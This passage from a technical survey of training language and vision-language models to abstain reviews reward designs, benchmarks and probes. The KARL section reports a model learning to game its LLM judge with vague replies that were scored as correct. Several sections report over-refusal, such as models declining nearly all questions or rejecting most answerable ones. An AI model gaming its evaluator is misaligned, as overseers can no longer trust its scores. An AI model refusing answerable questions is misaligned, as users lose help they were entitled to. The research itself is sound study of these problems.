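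If the model's stated confidence is below 0.5, SAVOR also enlarges the part of the image that received the most attention and asks again. The model abstains only if its second confidence is also below 0.5. Enlarging the image could turn a refusal into a correct answer for a clock that takes up only a few pixels, but it won't reveal the train. On the hardest part of POPE, a test of whether models see objects that aren't there, SAVOR had an ECE of 0.085, compared with 0.272 for reinforcement learning without its additions.

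### Rewarding a refusal for its reason

*HumblePRM* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) addresses the extrinsic boundary and InBoL's unexplained refusals. It trains a small model to judge another model's reasoning, first checking whether it describes the image correctly and then whether its confidence fits that description. In one example, a model shown unlabelled capsules may describe them accurately, then assume they are vitamins and give advice on storing them. A reward based only on the final reply can't show which step failed, but the two-step judge can penalize the unjustified assumption.

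The judge learned from 3,000 examples of reasoning. Half were sound, a quarter misdescribed the image, and a quarter described it correctly but drew a conclusion with too much or too little confidence. Reddy and colleagues then used the judge's verdicts as rewards to train Qwen 3.5 2B, a small open model.

GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all judged each test image too ambiguous to call safe or unsafe. A refusal counted as correct only if the tested model declined because of the ambiguity. Declining because it judged the image dangerous counted as an error, as did answering confidently.

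With the two-step reward, the model abstained for the right reason considerably more often than with a reward for the final reply alone, and its accuracy on clear images was roughly the same. A larger model, Gemma 4 E4B, also improved. However, the images all concern possible dangers, and the ambiguous ones are computer-generated, so it is unclear whether the method would help with ordinary gaps in the evidence, such as an expiry date on the other side of a carton.

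### Counting each lost answer

CA-DPO's 6.3-point drop in correct answers on A-OKVQA is a net change, so if the training also corrected some old errors, the model lost more than 6.3 points of the answers it used to get right. Zhang (2026) counts these losses individually in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, which matters because a corrected error doesn't help a user who relied on an answer the model lost. In one of Zhang's experiments, accuracy on answerable questions fell by only 0.37 points, but the model lost 62 correct answers and corrected 41 errors.

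Zhang's own method, ReFrain, leaves the answering model unchanged, like the Selector for visual question answering:

1. A probe reads the model's output scores for the first token of its answer and estimates whether the question is answerable.
2. On a separate set of answerable questions, the developer picks the highest threshold that loses no more than a chosen share of correct answers.
3. If the probe's score for a new question is below the threshold, the system replaces the answer with "none of the above", an option that every question includes.

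The test used multiple-choice questions. In 5,052 of them, the correct option was missing, the options didn't fit the question, or the image didn't match it. Another 5,626 were answerable. All methods started from the same version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which had already been trained to answer such questions.

| Method | Correct answers lost | Errors corrected | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
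| Starting model | – | – | 54.63% |
| ReFrain, no losses allowed | 0 | 0 | 61.94% |
| ReFrain, 0.5% losses allowed | 8 | 0 | 74.05% |
| Same probe, default threshold | 298 | 0 | 92.16% |
| CLIP-UP EmbLoRA, which adds an image–text matching signal | 62 | 41 | 64.65% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 140 | 33 | 87.47% |

The limits on losses apply to the questions used to set the threshold, but here they also held on the test questions. At a limit of 0.5%, ReFrain declined more unanswerable questions than CLIP-UP and lost far fewer correct answers. With the default threshold, the same probe lost 298 correct answers, which shows how much the losses depend on where the threshold is set.

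Whether fine-tuning on refusals is worse than ReFrain depends on how often users ask unanswerable questions. Compared with ReFrain at 0.5%, fine-tuning declines another 13.4% of the unanswerable questions and lowers accuracy on answerable ones by a further 1.8 points. If avoiding an error is worth as much as giving a correct answer, fine-tuning is better once more than about 12% of questions are unanswerable. In VizWiz, over a quarter were. On a second test with new images, fine-tuning lost only four correct answers and corrected five errors, and its refusal rate on unanswerable questions was 4.9 points higher than that of ReFrain at 0.5%.

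A filter is easier to adjust because changing the limit on losses requires no retraining. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) makes a similar case for text-only models. It found that training a model for accuracy and then filtering its answers by an external confidence estimate was competitive with training it to abstain, when both methods answered the same share of questions.

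ReFrain covers only the extrinsic boundary, though. Its probe predicts whether a question can be answered from the image and the options, so a question that is answerable but beyond the model's knowledge may pass the filter with a wrong answer. A developer would need a second filter to catch those errors, one that estimates whether the model's answer is right, and would have to count the correct answers it withholds.

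## TruthRL and KARL: rewarding abstention in reinforcement learning

A filter such as ReFrain withholds an answer after the model has produced it. Reinforcement learning can teach the model itself when to abstain, without example responses to imitate. Developers mostly use it to make models better at mathematics, science and programming, and reward only correct answers. This produces *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They solve harder problems than earlier models, but the training also seems to make them abstain less.

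### What reasoning training does to abstention

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on 20 datasets that contain over 35,000 unanswerable questions. The questions fall into six groups:

- nobody knows the answer;
- the question assumes something false;
- the answer may have changed since the model's training;
- the answer depends on personal opinion;
- the background information lacks a necessary detail;
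- it is unclear what the user wants.

For example, a dog owner says the prescribed dose is 5 mg per kilogram and asks how much medicine the dog needs, but doesn't say what the dog weighs. The researchers made unanswerable maths and science questions by taking ordinary problems and deleting everything before the final question.

Their main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Model size made almost no difference, even between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. To isolate the effect of reasoning training, they compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from. Recall was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models, and it was also lower on maths and science, the subjects of the training. Checkpoints from another model, Tülu 3, suggest the same cause, because abstention dropped after the stage that rewarded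 verifiably correct answers.

When the researchers let the reasoning model s1.1 write up to 4,096 tokens before answering instead of 512, its accuracy rose, but its recall stayed flat or fell. A system prompt that listed the situations calling for abstention raised recall without causing many more abstentions on answerable questions.

All of these models are now old, but newer open ones show a similar pattern. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, tested six families with 4 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. Even with a prompt warning that information might be missing, every reasoning model did worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, and worse on unanswerable questions than the 83 people in a small comparison study. The instruction-tuned versions, which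 had no reasoning training, did better on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. This comparison is weaker evidence than a fall in recall, because the gap between the two kinds of question can also widen when a model gets better at the answerable ones.

The reasoning models usually identified which detail was missing within the first quarter of their reasoning, then kept reasoning. Rewarding correct answers creates an incentive to continue.

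### How GRPO treats an abstention

Many reasoning models learn through *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which works as follows:

1. The model answers the same question several times, for example eight.
2. A program or another model gives each response a reward r.
3. Each response gets an *advantage*, which is its reward compared with the rest of the group: A = (r − mean)/standard deviation.
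4. An update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Two further terms keep the model from changing too much at once.

If every response in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. We ask for the railway station's opening year four times, and the model gives two wrong years and abstains twice. All four responses get −1, so the update doesn't favor abstaining over inventing a year. If instead one response is correct, one is an abstention and two are wrong, the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and the other three have −0.58 each, so the update discourages the abstention as much as each error. Over many questions, abstention can only become less common. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) found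 in *TruthRL* that it fell to nearly zero early in such training.

### TruthRL's three rewards

TruthRL changes only the reward. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. This is the scoring rule from the background section with the penalty set to 1. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes this form of reward as common.

In the group with two wrong years and two abstentions, the rewards are now −1, −1, 0 and 0. Their mean is −0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.5. Each wrong answer therefore has an advantage of (−1 + 0.5)/0.5 = −1 and each abstention has an advantage of (0 + 0.5)/0.5 = +1, so the model learns to prefer abstaining.

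Cutting the reward for abstaining to −0.9, barely better than the −1 for an error, would not change the advantages. The mean becomes −0.95 and the standard deviation 0.05, so each wrong answer still has an advantage of (−1 + 0.95)/0.05 = −1 and each abstention still has (−0.9 + 0.95)/0.05 = +1. Dividing by the standard deviation removes any information about how far apart the two rewards were.

The size of the abstention reward matters only if the group also contains a correct answer. The table shows the advantages in a group with one correct answer, one abstention and two wrong answers.

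| Reward for abstaining | Correct answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (same as an error) | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| −0.9 | +1.73 | −0.50 | −0.62 |
| 0 | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |

With a reward of 0, an abstention has a positive advantage whenever the wrong answers in its group outnumber the correct ones.

Wei and colleagues trained several open models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The models worked from memory alone in one condition and also received search results in the other. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's averages over the four sets. The truthfulness score, like InBoL's trust score, is correct answers minus wrong ones.

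| Training | Memory: correct / wrong | Truthfulness | With search: correct / wrong | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 / 53.1 | −20.9 | 37.7 / 54.1 | −16.4 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 / 33.5 | −13.6 | 40.1 / 48.8 | −8.7 |
| GRPO, right-or-wrong reward | 36.7 / 63.3 | −26.7 | 52.2 / 47.7 | 4.5 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 / 20.5 | 10.5 | 44.4 / 18.8 | 25.6 |

On CRAG itself, with search results, TruthRL cut wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised correct ones from 48.8% to 56.6%.

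The fairest way to measure how many correct answers TruthRL loses by abstaining is to compare it with a model given the same training but a right-or-wrong reward. When answering from memory, TruthRL gives 5.7 fewer correct answers and 42.8 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, so it scores higher at any error penalty above about 0.13. With search results, it gives 7.8 fewer correct answers and 28.9 fewer wrong ones, for a break-even penalty of 0.27. In both settings, it loses far fewer correct answers per error avoided than the fine-tuning methods do on A-OKVQA.

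TruthRL also carried over better than R-Tuning to a new subject, the school maths problems in GSM8K. The untrained model got 83.0% of them right. The R-Tuning model declined 91.3% of the questions, while the TruthRL model declined 2.7% and got 84.6% right.

Wei and colleagues say that their model abstains only when it lacks the knowledge to answer. Their evidence is that it abstained on 84.5% of a set of hard CRAG questions that almost no method could answer. Like other tests made up of such questions, this one can't show whether the model also abstains on questions it could answer. The model gave fewer correct answers than the one trained with the right-or-wrong reward, which suggests that it sometimes does.

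### Which parts of TruthRL matter

Training on fresh responses seems to matter. Wei and colleagues also tried DPO with a fixed set of preference pairs, which scored an average of −10.1 for truthfulness with search results. Rebuilding the pairs from the model's own new responses raised the score to 12.6 by the third round, but it fell to −2.0 after a fourth, compared with 25.6 for TruthRL.

A more elaborate variant of the reward lowered the average score from 25.6 to 23.2. The researchers sampled 256 answers to each training question beforehand and gave abstention a reward of 1 if none of them was correct. The score probably fell because the model kept learning while the labels from that sampling stayed fixed, the same dynamic conflict that Zhu and colleagues found in fine-tuning.

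The method for grading answers had a much larger effect. When a rule-based program replaced a language model as the judge, wrong answers on CRAG fell to 3.6% and truthfulness to −3.6, so the model gave no correct answers. Such a program can reject a correct answer for not matching the wording of the answer key, and if correct answers earn −1, the model does best by abstaining on almost every question.

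Wei and colleagues also varied the abstention reward on CRAG.

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 34.7 | 3.1 |

They conclude that a neutral reward of 0 for abstaining strikes the best balance. But their truthfulness score uses a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, which is the same trade-off that a reward of 0 sets. A reward of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 3, and at that penalty it scores higher than a reward of 0.

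### KARL and the abstention trap

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained the same Llama model with TruthRL's reward, but on Natural Questions, and got a worse result. Early in training, abstentions rose quickly and correct answers fell. With the smallest batches, 64 questions per update, the model soon abstained on every question. Every response then earned 0, so all the advantages were zero and training could not undo the change. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap".

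They trace it to groups that contain wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answer. Among the groups that affect how often the model abstains, this kind was the most common early in training. As the worked example showed, such a group always pushes the model towards abstaining. The push is strongest when abstentions are rare. If one response in eight is an abstention and the other seven are wrong, the abstention has an advantage of +2.65 and each error has −0.38. Training on these groups presumably gives the model a general habit of abstaining, which then spreads to questions it could answer.

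Lowering the abstention reward is a poor remedy. If it is −0.9, a model maximizing its expected reward should answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds 5%. But if the model gets a question right one time in ten, a group with one abstention and seven attempts has a 48% chance of containing no right answer. The abstention then still has an advantage of +2.65. If at least one attempt is right, the abstention's advantage is negative but much smaller in size. On average, the update pushes the model to abstain on this question, even though answering has a higher expected reward.

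KARL changes both the reward and the order of training:

1. The model gives eight responses to a question.
2. If at least one is correct, the question counts as solvable. Correct answers earn 1, while errors and abstentions both earn −1.
3. If none is correct, abstentions earn 1 and errors earn −1.
4. For the first half of training, only half of the questions use this reward. The others use a right-or-wrong reward, under which groups without a correct answer have no effect.
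5. For the second half of training, all questions use the new reward.

The labels stay up to date because they come from the model's latest responses. The new reward alone doesn't address the trap, since a group with only errors and abstentions gets the same advantages as under TruthRL. Instead, the right-or-wrong questions in the first half weaken the push toward abstention.

The table shows the percentages of correct and wrong answers for Llama 3.1 8B. KARL scores higher than TruthRL's reward when the penalty is below the value in the last column.

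| Test | No training | Right-or-wrong reward | TruthRL's reward | KARL | KARL better below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 38.7 / 55.3 | 56.3 / 43.7 | 34.9 / 11.5 | 42.7 / 16.7 | 1.5 |
| TriviaQA | 71.6 / 27.1 | 76.8 / 23.2 | 61.4 / 6.3 | 67.9 / 8.6 | 2.8 |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 55.8 / 43.9 | 66.0 / 34.0 | 39.0 / 4.0 | 57.7 / 9.5 | 3.4 |
| ARC (science exam questions) | 81.7 / 18.0 | 82.4 / 17.6 | 71.9 / 10.0 | 80.0 / 10.9 | 9.0 |

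KARL gives more correct answers than TruthRL's reward on every test, but also makes some extra errors. That trade-off is good for most everyday uses, but may not be for reading medicine labels. It was less favourable on Qwen2.5-7B, where KARL gave 14.4 points more correct answers on Natural Questions but also 19.1 points more wrong ones. TruthRL's reward was therefore better there even at a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, though KARL still scored far higher on Gao and colleagues' own reliability measure, 51.3 to 26.0.

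The KARL paper also says that KARL reduces errors while maintaining accuracy, but this is true only relative to the untrained model. Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward raised Llama's correct answers on Natural Questions to 56.3%. With KARL, the share of correct answers is 13.6 points lower than that, and the share of wrong answers is 27 points lower. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0, KARL scores higher overall only when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.5 points.

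Further experiments show that the order of training matters more than the new reward. When Llama was trained with the new reward throughout, it gave 36.0% correct and 14.0% wrong answers on Natural Questions, close to the result with TruthRL's reward. Using only the right-or-wrong reward in the first half eliminated abstentions, so the second half had none to reinforce and the model never resumed abstaining. Training on easy questions had a similar effect. When the untrained model could already answer about 90% of the training questions, KARL's abstention rate ended up at 0.5%, and 51.0% of its answers were wrong.

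The researchers also had to prevent the model from exploiting the judge, a language model that initially sorted all responses into correct, wrong and abstaining. The trained model learned to write vague replies, and the judge counted these as correct if they contained the answer and as abstentions if they didn't. A program now looks for phrases such as "I don't know" first, and the judge evaluates only the remaining replies.

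### Turning the abstention reward up and down

TruthRL's comparison covers three reward values on one dataset. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied the reward for abstaining over a wider range on two small models, IBM's Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B. The models answered multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the reward for abstaining set the confidence threshold above which answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining.

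| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: correct / wrong / declined | Qwen3: correct / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

Granite goes from answering nearly everything to declining nearly everything within a narrow range, while Qwen3 changes gradually. This is probably because Granite gets about half the questions right and is poor at telling which half. A model that can't distinguish easy questions from hard ones should answer them all when the threshold is below its overall accuracy and decline them all when the threshold is above it.

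Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards for abstaining reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy, but their baseline makes this doubtful. Before training, Qwen3 with the "I don't know" option got 65.4% right and 27.3% wrong. Training with a reward of 0 left errors about the same and lowered correct answers by 9.7 points. A reward of 0.3 lowered errors by 17.0 points and correct answers by 17.4, so it helps only if the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 1, where a correct answer scores 1. The test set had around 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be chance.

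A reward that suits one task may also fail on another. Granite almost never abstained on harder maths problems with open answers, so reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25 had almost no abstentions to reinforce, and the abstention rate stayed at zero. Jha and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on R-Tuning labels before reinforcement learning with the same reward. This time it declined 81.2% of the problems and got only 8.6% right.

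### A reward without the trap

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found the same collapse outside question answering. They trained a small network to navigate a maze, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, 0 for an error and c for retreating to a nearby safe square. With c at 0.4, the network soon learned to retreat every time under both GRPO and a related method, RLOO. Under RLOO, this happened at every value of 0.3 or more, while at 0.1 the network stopped retreating altogether. RLOO normally doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so that division can't be the whole explanation for the collapse.

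They attribute this to the learning signal disappearing as a model settles on one outcome. They prove that the gradient of the expected reward, which sets the direction and size of each update, shrinks in proportion to the combined probability of all other outcomes. Training therefore only weakly pushes a model that abstains 99% of the time towards answering, even if answering would earn a higher reward.

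GracefulRL, their remedy, maximizes logarithms of probabilities:

J = (1 − c) log p(correct) + c log(1 − p(wrong))

The slope of log p is 1/p, so an increase in p(correct) is worth 100 times as much at 1% as at 100%. This offsets the shrinking signal, as long as the model still sometimes produces a correct answer. The constant c sets how cautious the model is. When c is 0, only correct answers count, and when it is near 1, the model mainly avoids errors.

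Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on maths problems at five levels of c, each paired with a line in the prompt. The least cautious line told the model to always attempt an answer, and the most cautious told it to avoid guessing. On AIME, a difficult maths competition, the most cautious line cut the 4-billion-parameter model's errors from 79.1% to 8.9% and its correct answers by 3.1 percentage points. That is an excellent trade-off at almost any penalty, but the model solved at most 20.9% of the problems to begin with, so it lost at least about a seventh of its correct answers. Unlike the small models in Moon's experiments, this one learned in training what each line meant, so a user can choose the level of caution without retraining.

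The training also helped with the loss of abstention that Kirichenko and colleagues found in earlier reasoning models. On AbstentionBench, the model's F1 score for abstention, which balances missed abstentions against needless ones, rose from 0.472 with a less cautious line to 0.677 with the most cautious one. An instruction-tuned Qwen3 model of the same size scored 0.590. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to make models worse at abstaining, and the earlier loss probably came from what the reward left out.

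### Rewards for missing information and for images

TruthRL and KARL deal mainly with the intrinsic boundary, because their training questions have known answers. In principle, the same rewards work for the extrinsic boundary. If a model is asked whether a train is waiting behind the photographer, any definite answer counts as wrong, so each group contains only errors and abstentions, and training pushes the model to abstain. But a training set with many such questions would probably make the abstention trap more likely. The rewards also don't favor responses that tell the user what is missing.

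*Abstain-R1* (2026) rewards giving such a reason on text-only questions. When a question is unanswerable, the model earns 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and 1 if it also correctly identifies the missing information. Tsvilodub and colleagues designed a reward for GRPO that penalizes the model for continuing to reason after it has worked out whether something is missing. This reward improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%, while the models kept their ability to answer.

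It may take very little training to change this behaviour. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) used one unanswerable arithmetic problem and no reward, training Qwen3 models to imitate a frozen copy of themselves that was prompted to abstain. Ten updates improved abstention on seven benchmarks, including ones on history and graduate-level science. For the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, this worked better than training on more than a thousand examples. The models could probably already detect missing information in all these subjects, since so little training could hardly have taught them to.

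For vision-language models, the closest counterpart to TruthRL is *Knowing What Not to Answer* (2026). It fine-tunes a model on its dataset, KoNA, and then applies GRPO. Fine-tuning first should help, since GRPO can only reinforce abstentions that the model already produces. GPT-5-mini scores the parts of each reply and deducts 0.3 for a factual error. Its scores exactly matched those of Claude Haiku 4.5 in 90.1% of cases and those of Gemini 2.5 Flash in 85.2%. Either of those judges would therefore have given a different reward in a fair number of cases, and TruthRL's failure with a rule-based judge shows how much the choice of judge can matter.

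KoNA includes questions about things the image doesn't show, along with false premises, things nobody knows, tasks the model can't perform and unsafe requests. None of these categories depends on what a particular model knows, so a question about the year the station opened doesn't fit any of them. SAVOR's reward covers such questions because, like KARL's, it depends on how often the model's own answers are wrong.

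## VAD-R and Rep2Act: models that register missing evidence and answer anyway

To train or test a model on missing evidence, researchers need questions that can't be answered from the image. Collections of real users' questions, such as VizWiz, are rare, so most teams take answerable questions and alter them. The alterations can leave traces that let a model identify the unanswerable questions without comparing them with the image.

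### Altering questions and images

In *UNK-VQA*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2023) altered ordinary questions about photographs, or the photographs. They changed questions by swapping a noun, such as "bridge" for "tunnel", or changing a negation. They changed photographs by substituting a similar picture, masking the relevant object, or covering it with another part of the picture. At least three crowd workers then judged whether each altered question still had an answer.

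In *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) built a test called MM-UPD from multiple-choice questions by removing the correct option, replacing all the options with unrelated ones, or pairing the question with the wrong image.

*TUBench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes unanswerable questions about screenshots of code, photographs, geometry diagrams and tables. The researchers made some questions unanswerable by, for example, deleting a condition from a geometry problem or blanking out a table cell that the question depended on. For photographs, annotators wrote questions about things that were hidden, too small to make out or outside the frame. GPT-4o correctly classified only 36% of the questions about things outside the frame, such as the train behind the photographer. When the researchers replaced the photographs with random ones in a sample of 50 unanswerable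 questions, its score rose from 60% to 98%. Tests with mismatched pictures are therefore much easier than tests with relevant but insufficient ones.

In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) measured how well each test's labels can be predicted from partial input. They showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B either the question and its answer options without the image, or the image alone, then trained a probe on the model's hidden states to predict whether the question was answerable. The table shows the probe's accuracy.

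| Test | Question and options only | Image only |
|---|---|---|
| UNK-VQA | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| MM-UPD, all questions | 90.2% | 54.4% |
| MM-UPD, correct option removed | 99.8% | 57.4% |
| MM-UPD, unrelated options | 98.1% | 50.0% |
| MM-UPD, wrong image | 50.0% | 74.7% |
| TUBench, all questions | 68.7% | 60.9% |
| TUBench, photographs | 77.9% | 50.1% |
| TUBench, tables | 50.0% | 99.7% |

UNK-VQA hardly leaks its labels, since always guessing the more common label would also score 54%. This is probably because its answerable questions are altered too, so signs of editing don't reveal which questions are unanswerable. In TUBench's tables, by contrast, only the unanswerable questions come with blanked cells.

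The 98% for unrelated options in MM-UPD is less of a flaw than it looks, because reading the text is the right way to notice that a question about a car's colour has four cities as its options. The figure does mean that this part of the test doesn't measure how well a model uses images.

A leak is most harmful in training, where a model can learn the shortcut instead of the skill, and may matter less when the data is used only to test a model that hasn't trained on it. He and colleagues also blanked out irrelevant cells in 168 answerable tables, and the leading models did about as well on these as on the intact tables. A trained probe could predict the label from the blanks, but these models apparently didn't treat blanks as a sign that a question was unanswerable.

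### A test made from unedited photographs

He and Chen built their own test, VAD-R (Visual Answerability Diagnosis with Rationales), from photographs that nobody had altered:

1. Qwen3.5-122B, a large open model, wrote questions about photographs from a collection called DOCCI. For each question, it explained how the picture supports the answer or what evidence is missing. An initial quality filter left 30,386 questions.
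2. A probe guessed from the text alone whether each question was answerable. He and Chen kept roughly the third on which it did worst, which left 8,357 questions.
3. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, checked the 4,066 unanswerable questions among them against the photographs and passed 926.
4. The researchers added 926 answerable questions, for a total of 1,852. They set aside 1,226 for training, 326 for development and 300 for the final test.

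On the final test questions, a new probe scored 48.2% from the text and 47.6% from the image, about the same as guessing. With only 300 examples to learn from, it could have missed a subtle leak, but probably not one as large as the one in TUBench's 400 table questions.

About 44% of the VAD-R questions ask for a count. The rest ask about the positions of objects, text or symbols, and attributes such as colour. Each unanswerable question has one or more of six labels for what is missing.

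| Evidence gap | Share of unanswerable questions |
|---|---|
| Too small or too low in resolution | 52.4% |
| Hidden or not visible | 44.3% |
| Outside the frame | 11.4% |
| Unreadable text | 11.1% |
| Not present in the scene | 9.5% |
| Requires outside information | 1.7% |

The largest category is hard to assign to either the extrinsic or the intrinsic boundary, because a better model might make out a detail that is too small for Qwen3.6-27B. One human expert reviewed 100 test questions and found 93 labels correct, 6 wrong and 1 borderline. Qwen3.6-27B checked only the unanswerable questions, so some questions labelled answerable may also lack sufficient evidence.

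### One question, two prompts

He and Chen tested eight open and three closed models on the 300 questions, using two prompts. One contained only the question, and the other asked for a yes or no answer to "Based only on the image, can a viewer reliably answer the question?"

| Model | Unanswerable questions declined when asked directly | Unanswerable questions flagged when asked to judge | Answerable questions accepted when asked to judge |
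|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 13.3% | 68.0% | 81.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.5% | 90.1% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.3% | 96.7% | 86.0% |
| Average of eight open models | 11.4% | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Average of three closed models | 16.3% | 94.9% | 68.4% |

The models flagged most of the unanswerable questions when asked to judge whether the photograph contained the answer, but they attempted nearly every question when asked it directly. The gap was widest for counting questions, where no untrained model declined more than 13% of the unanswerable ones when asked directly.

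Part of the gap comes from the wording, since "reliably" makes a cautious "no" more likely. Claude Haiku 4.5 said no so often that it rejected even the answerable questions over 60% of the time. Qwen3.6-27B's result is also inflated, because it had already judged every unanswerable question in the test to be unanswerable. Qwen3.6-27B also decided whether each direct response counted as an abstention.

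The closed models are small versions, but larger ones from 2025 behaved similarly in a separate test. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) removed or corrupted the evidence in university-level science questions. With a standard prompt, GPT-5 declined 4.9% of these and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 1.2%. A stricter prompt that spelled out the consequences of wrong answers raised the rates to 37.2% and 41.7%. GPT-5's accuracy on answerable questions fell from 68.3% to 61.8%, while Claude's barely changed. Adding a verifier that could overrule Claude's answers raised its abstention rate to 82.9% but cut its accuracy on answerable questions from 60.7% to 38.2%.

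### What asking first would cost

A developer could have a model first judge whether each question is answerable, and show its answer only if it judges that it is. For the closed models in He and Chen's test, this would raise the share of unanswerable questions declined by 78.6 points on average. It would also lower the share of answerable questions answered by 29.6 points, from 98.0% to 68.4%.

As with ReFrain, whether that is worthwhile depends on how often users ask unanswerable questions. If u is their share, G the gain in unanswerable questions declined and L the loss in answerable questions answered, asking first pays when the penalty λ for a wrong answer satisfies

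λ > (1 − u)L / (uG).

The formula treats every lost answer as correct, so it gives an upper limit on the break-even penalty. The next table gives this limit for a balanced test, for VizWiz, where 29% of questions are unanswerable, and for a service where only 5% are.

| Model | 50% unanswerable | 29% unanswerable | 5% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.13 | 0.32 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.28 | 0.69 | 5.3 |
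| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.69 | 1.7 | 13 |

Asking first whether a question can be answered seems to do little harm on a test where half the questions are unanswerable, but most services probably receive a much smaller share. If 5% of questions were unanswerable, the check could make Claude Haiku 4.5 less useful unless an error did up to 13 times as much harm as a correct answer did good. He and Chen count any attempt at an answerable question as a success, so their figures don't show how many correct answers the check would lose.

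### An answerability direction in the hidden states

To test whether a model registers missing evidence even when it answers, He and Chen examined the hidden states of Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B at the last token of the prompt. They used the same kind of probe as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, but its direction runs from the average hidden state for unanswerable training questions to the average for answerable ones. A positive score suggests that the question is answerable.

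AUROC again measures how often a random answerable question outscores a random unanswerable one. Suppose two answerable questions score 1.2 and 0.4, and two unanswerable ones score 0.6 and −0.9. The answerable question scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

He and Chen computed a separate direction for each prompt. In layer 31 of the 3B model, the direction from the judgement prompt separated that prompt's hidden states with an AUROC of 0.920. The same direction separated hidden states from the direct prompt with an AUROC of 0.900. In layer 22 of the 7B model, the two figures were 0.945 and 0.940. They conclude that the two prompts share an answerability direction, so the model represents the lack of evidence even when nobody asks about it.

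These scores come from the 326 development questions. Results from an existing method, LVLM-LP, support the finding on the test questions. LVLM-LP leaves the model unchanged and trains a classifier on the model's scores for every possible first token of its response. Its AUROC was 0.907 for the 3B model and 0.958 for the 7B model. Information about answerability therefore reaches the model's output scores, but usually doesn't make a refusal the most likely response. He and Chen suspect this is because training mostly rewards answering.

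### How Rep2Act turns the signal into a decision

Rep2Act, short for "representation to action", trains the model to commit to a decision before it writes anything else. Each response begins with a routing token b, which is A for answerable or U for unanswerable. An explanation r and a final reply a follow. For an image v and a question q, the probability of the whole response is

p(b, r, a | v, q) = p(b | v, q) × p(r | v, q, b) × p(a | v, q, b, r).

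Training adds three losses to the usual one for predicting the next token.

The *routing loss* trains a small classifier, called the routing head, to predict A or U from the model's later layers. The loss is the negative log of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. The classifier first trains alone for three epochs, then together with small add-on weights in the model.

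The *signed margin loss* acts on the model's own scores for the two tokens, z_A and z_U:

L_margin = max(0, 1 − s(z_A − z_U))

Here, s is 1 for an answerable question and −1 for an unanswerable one. If a question is unanswerable and the scores are 2.0 for A and 2.4 for U, the correct token, U, leads by 0.4 and the loss is 0.6. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 1.4. The loss is zero only when the correct token leads by at least 1.

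The *route-contrastive loss* keeps the rest of the response consistent with the token. Training computes the prediction loss on the reference explanation and reply twice, first after the correct token and then after the wrong one. Let g be the average amount by which the wrong token raises this loss. The added loss is max(0, 0.1 − g), which is zero once g reaches 0.1.

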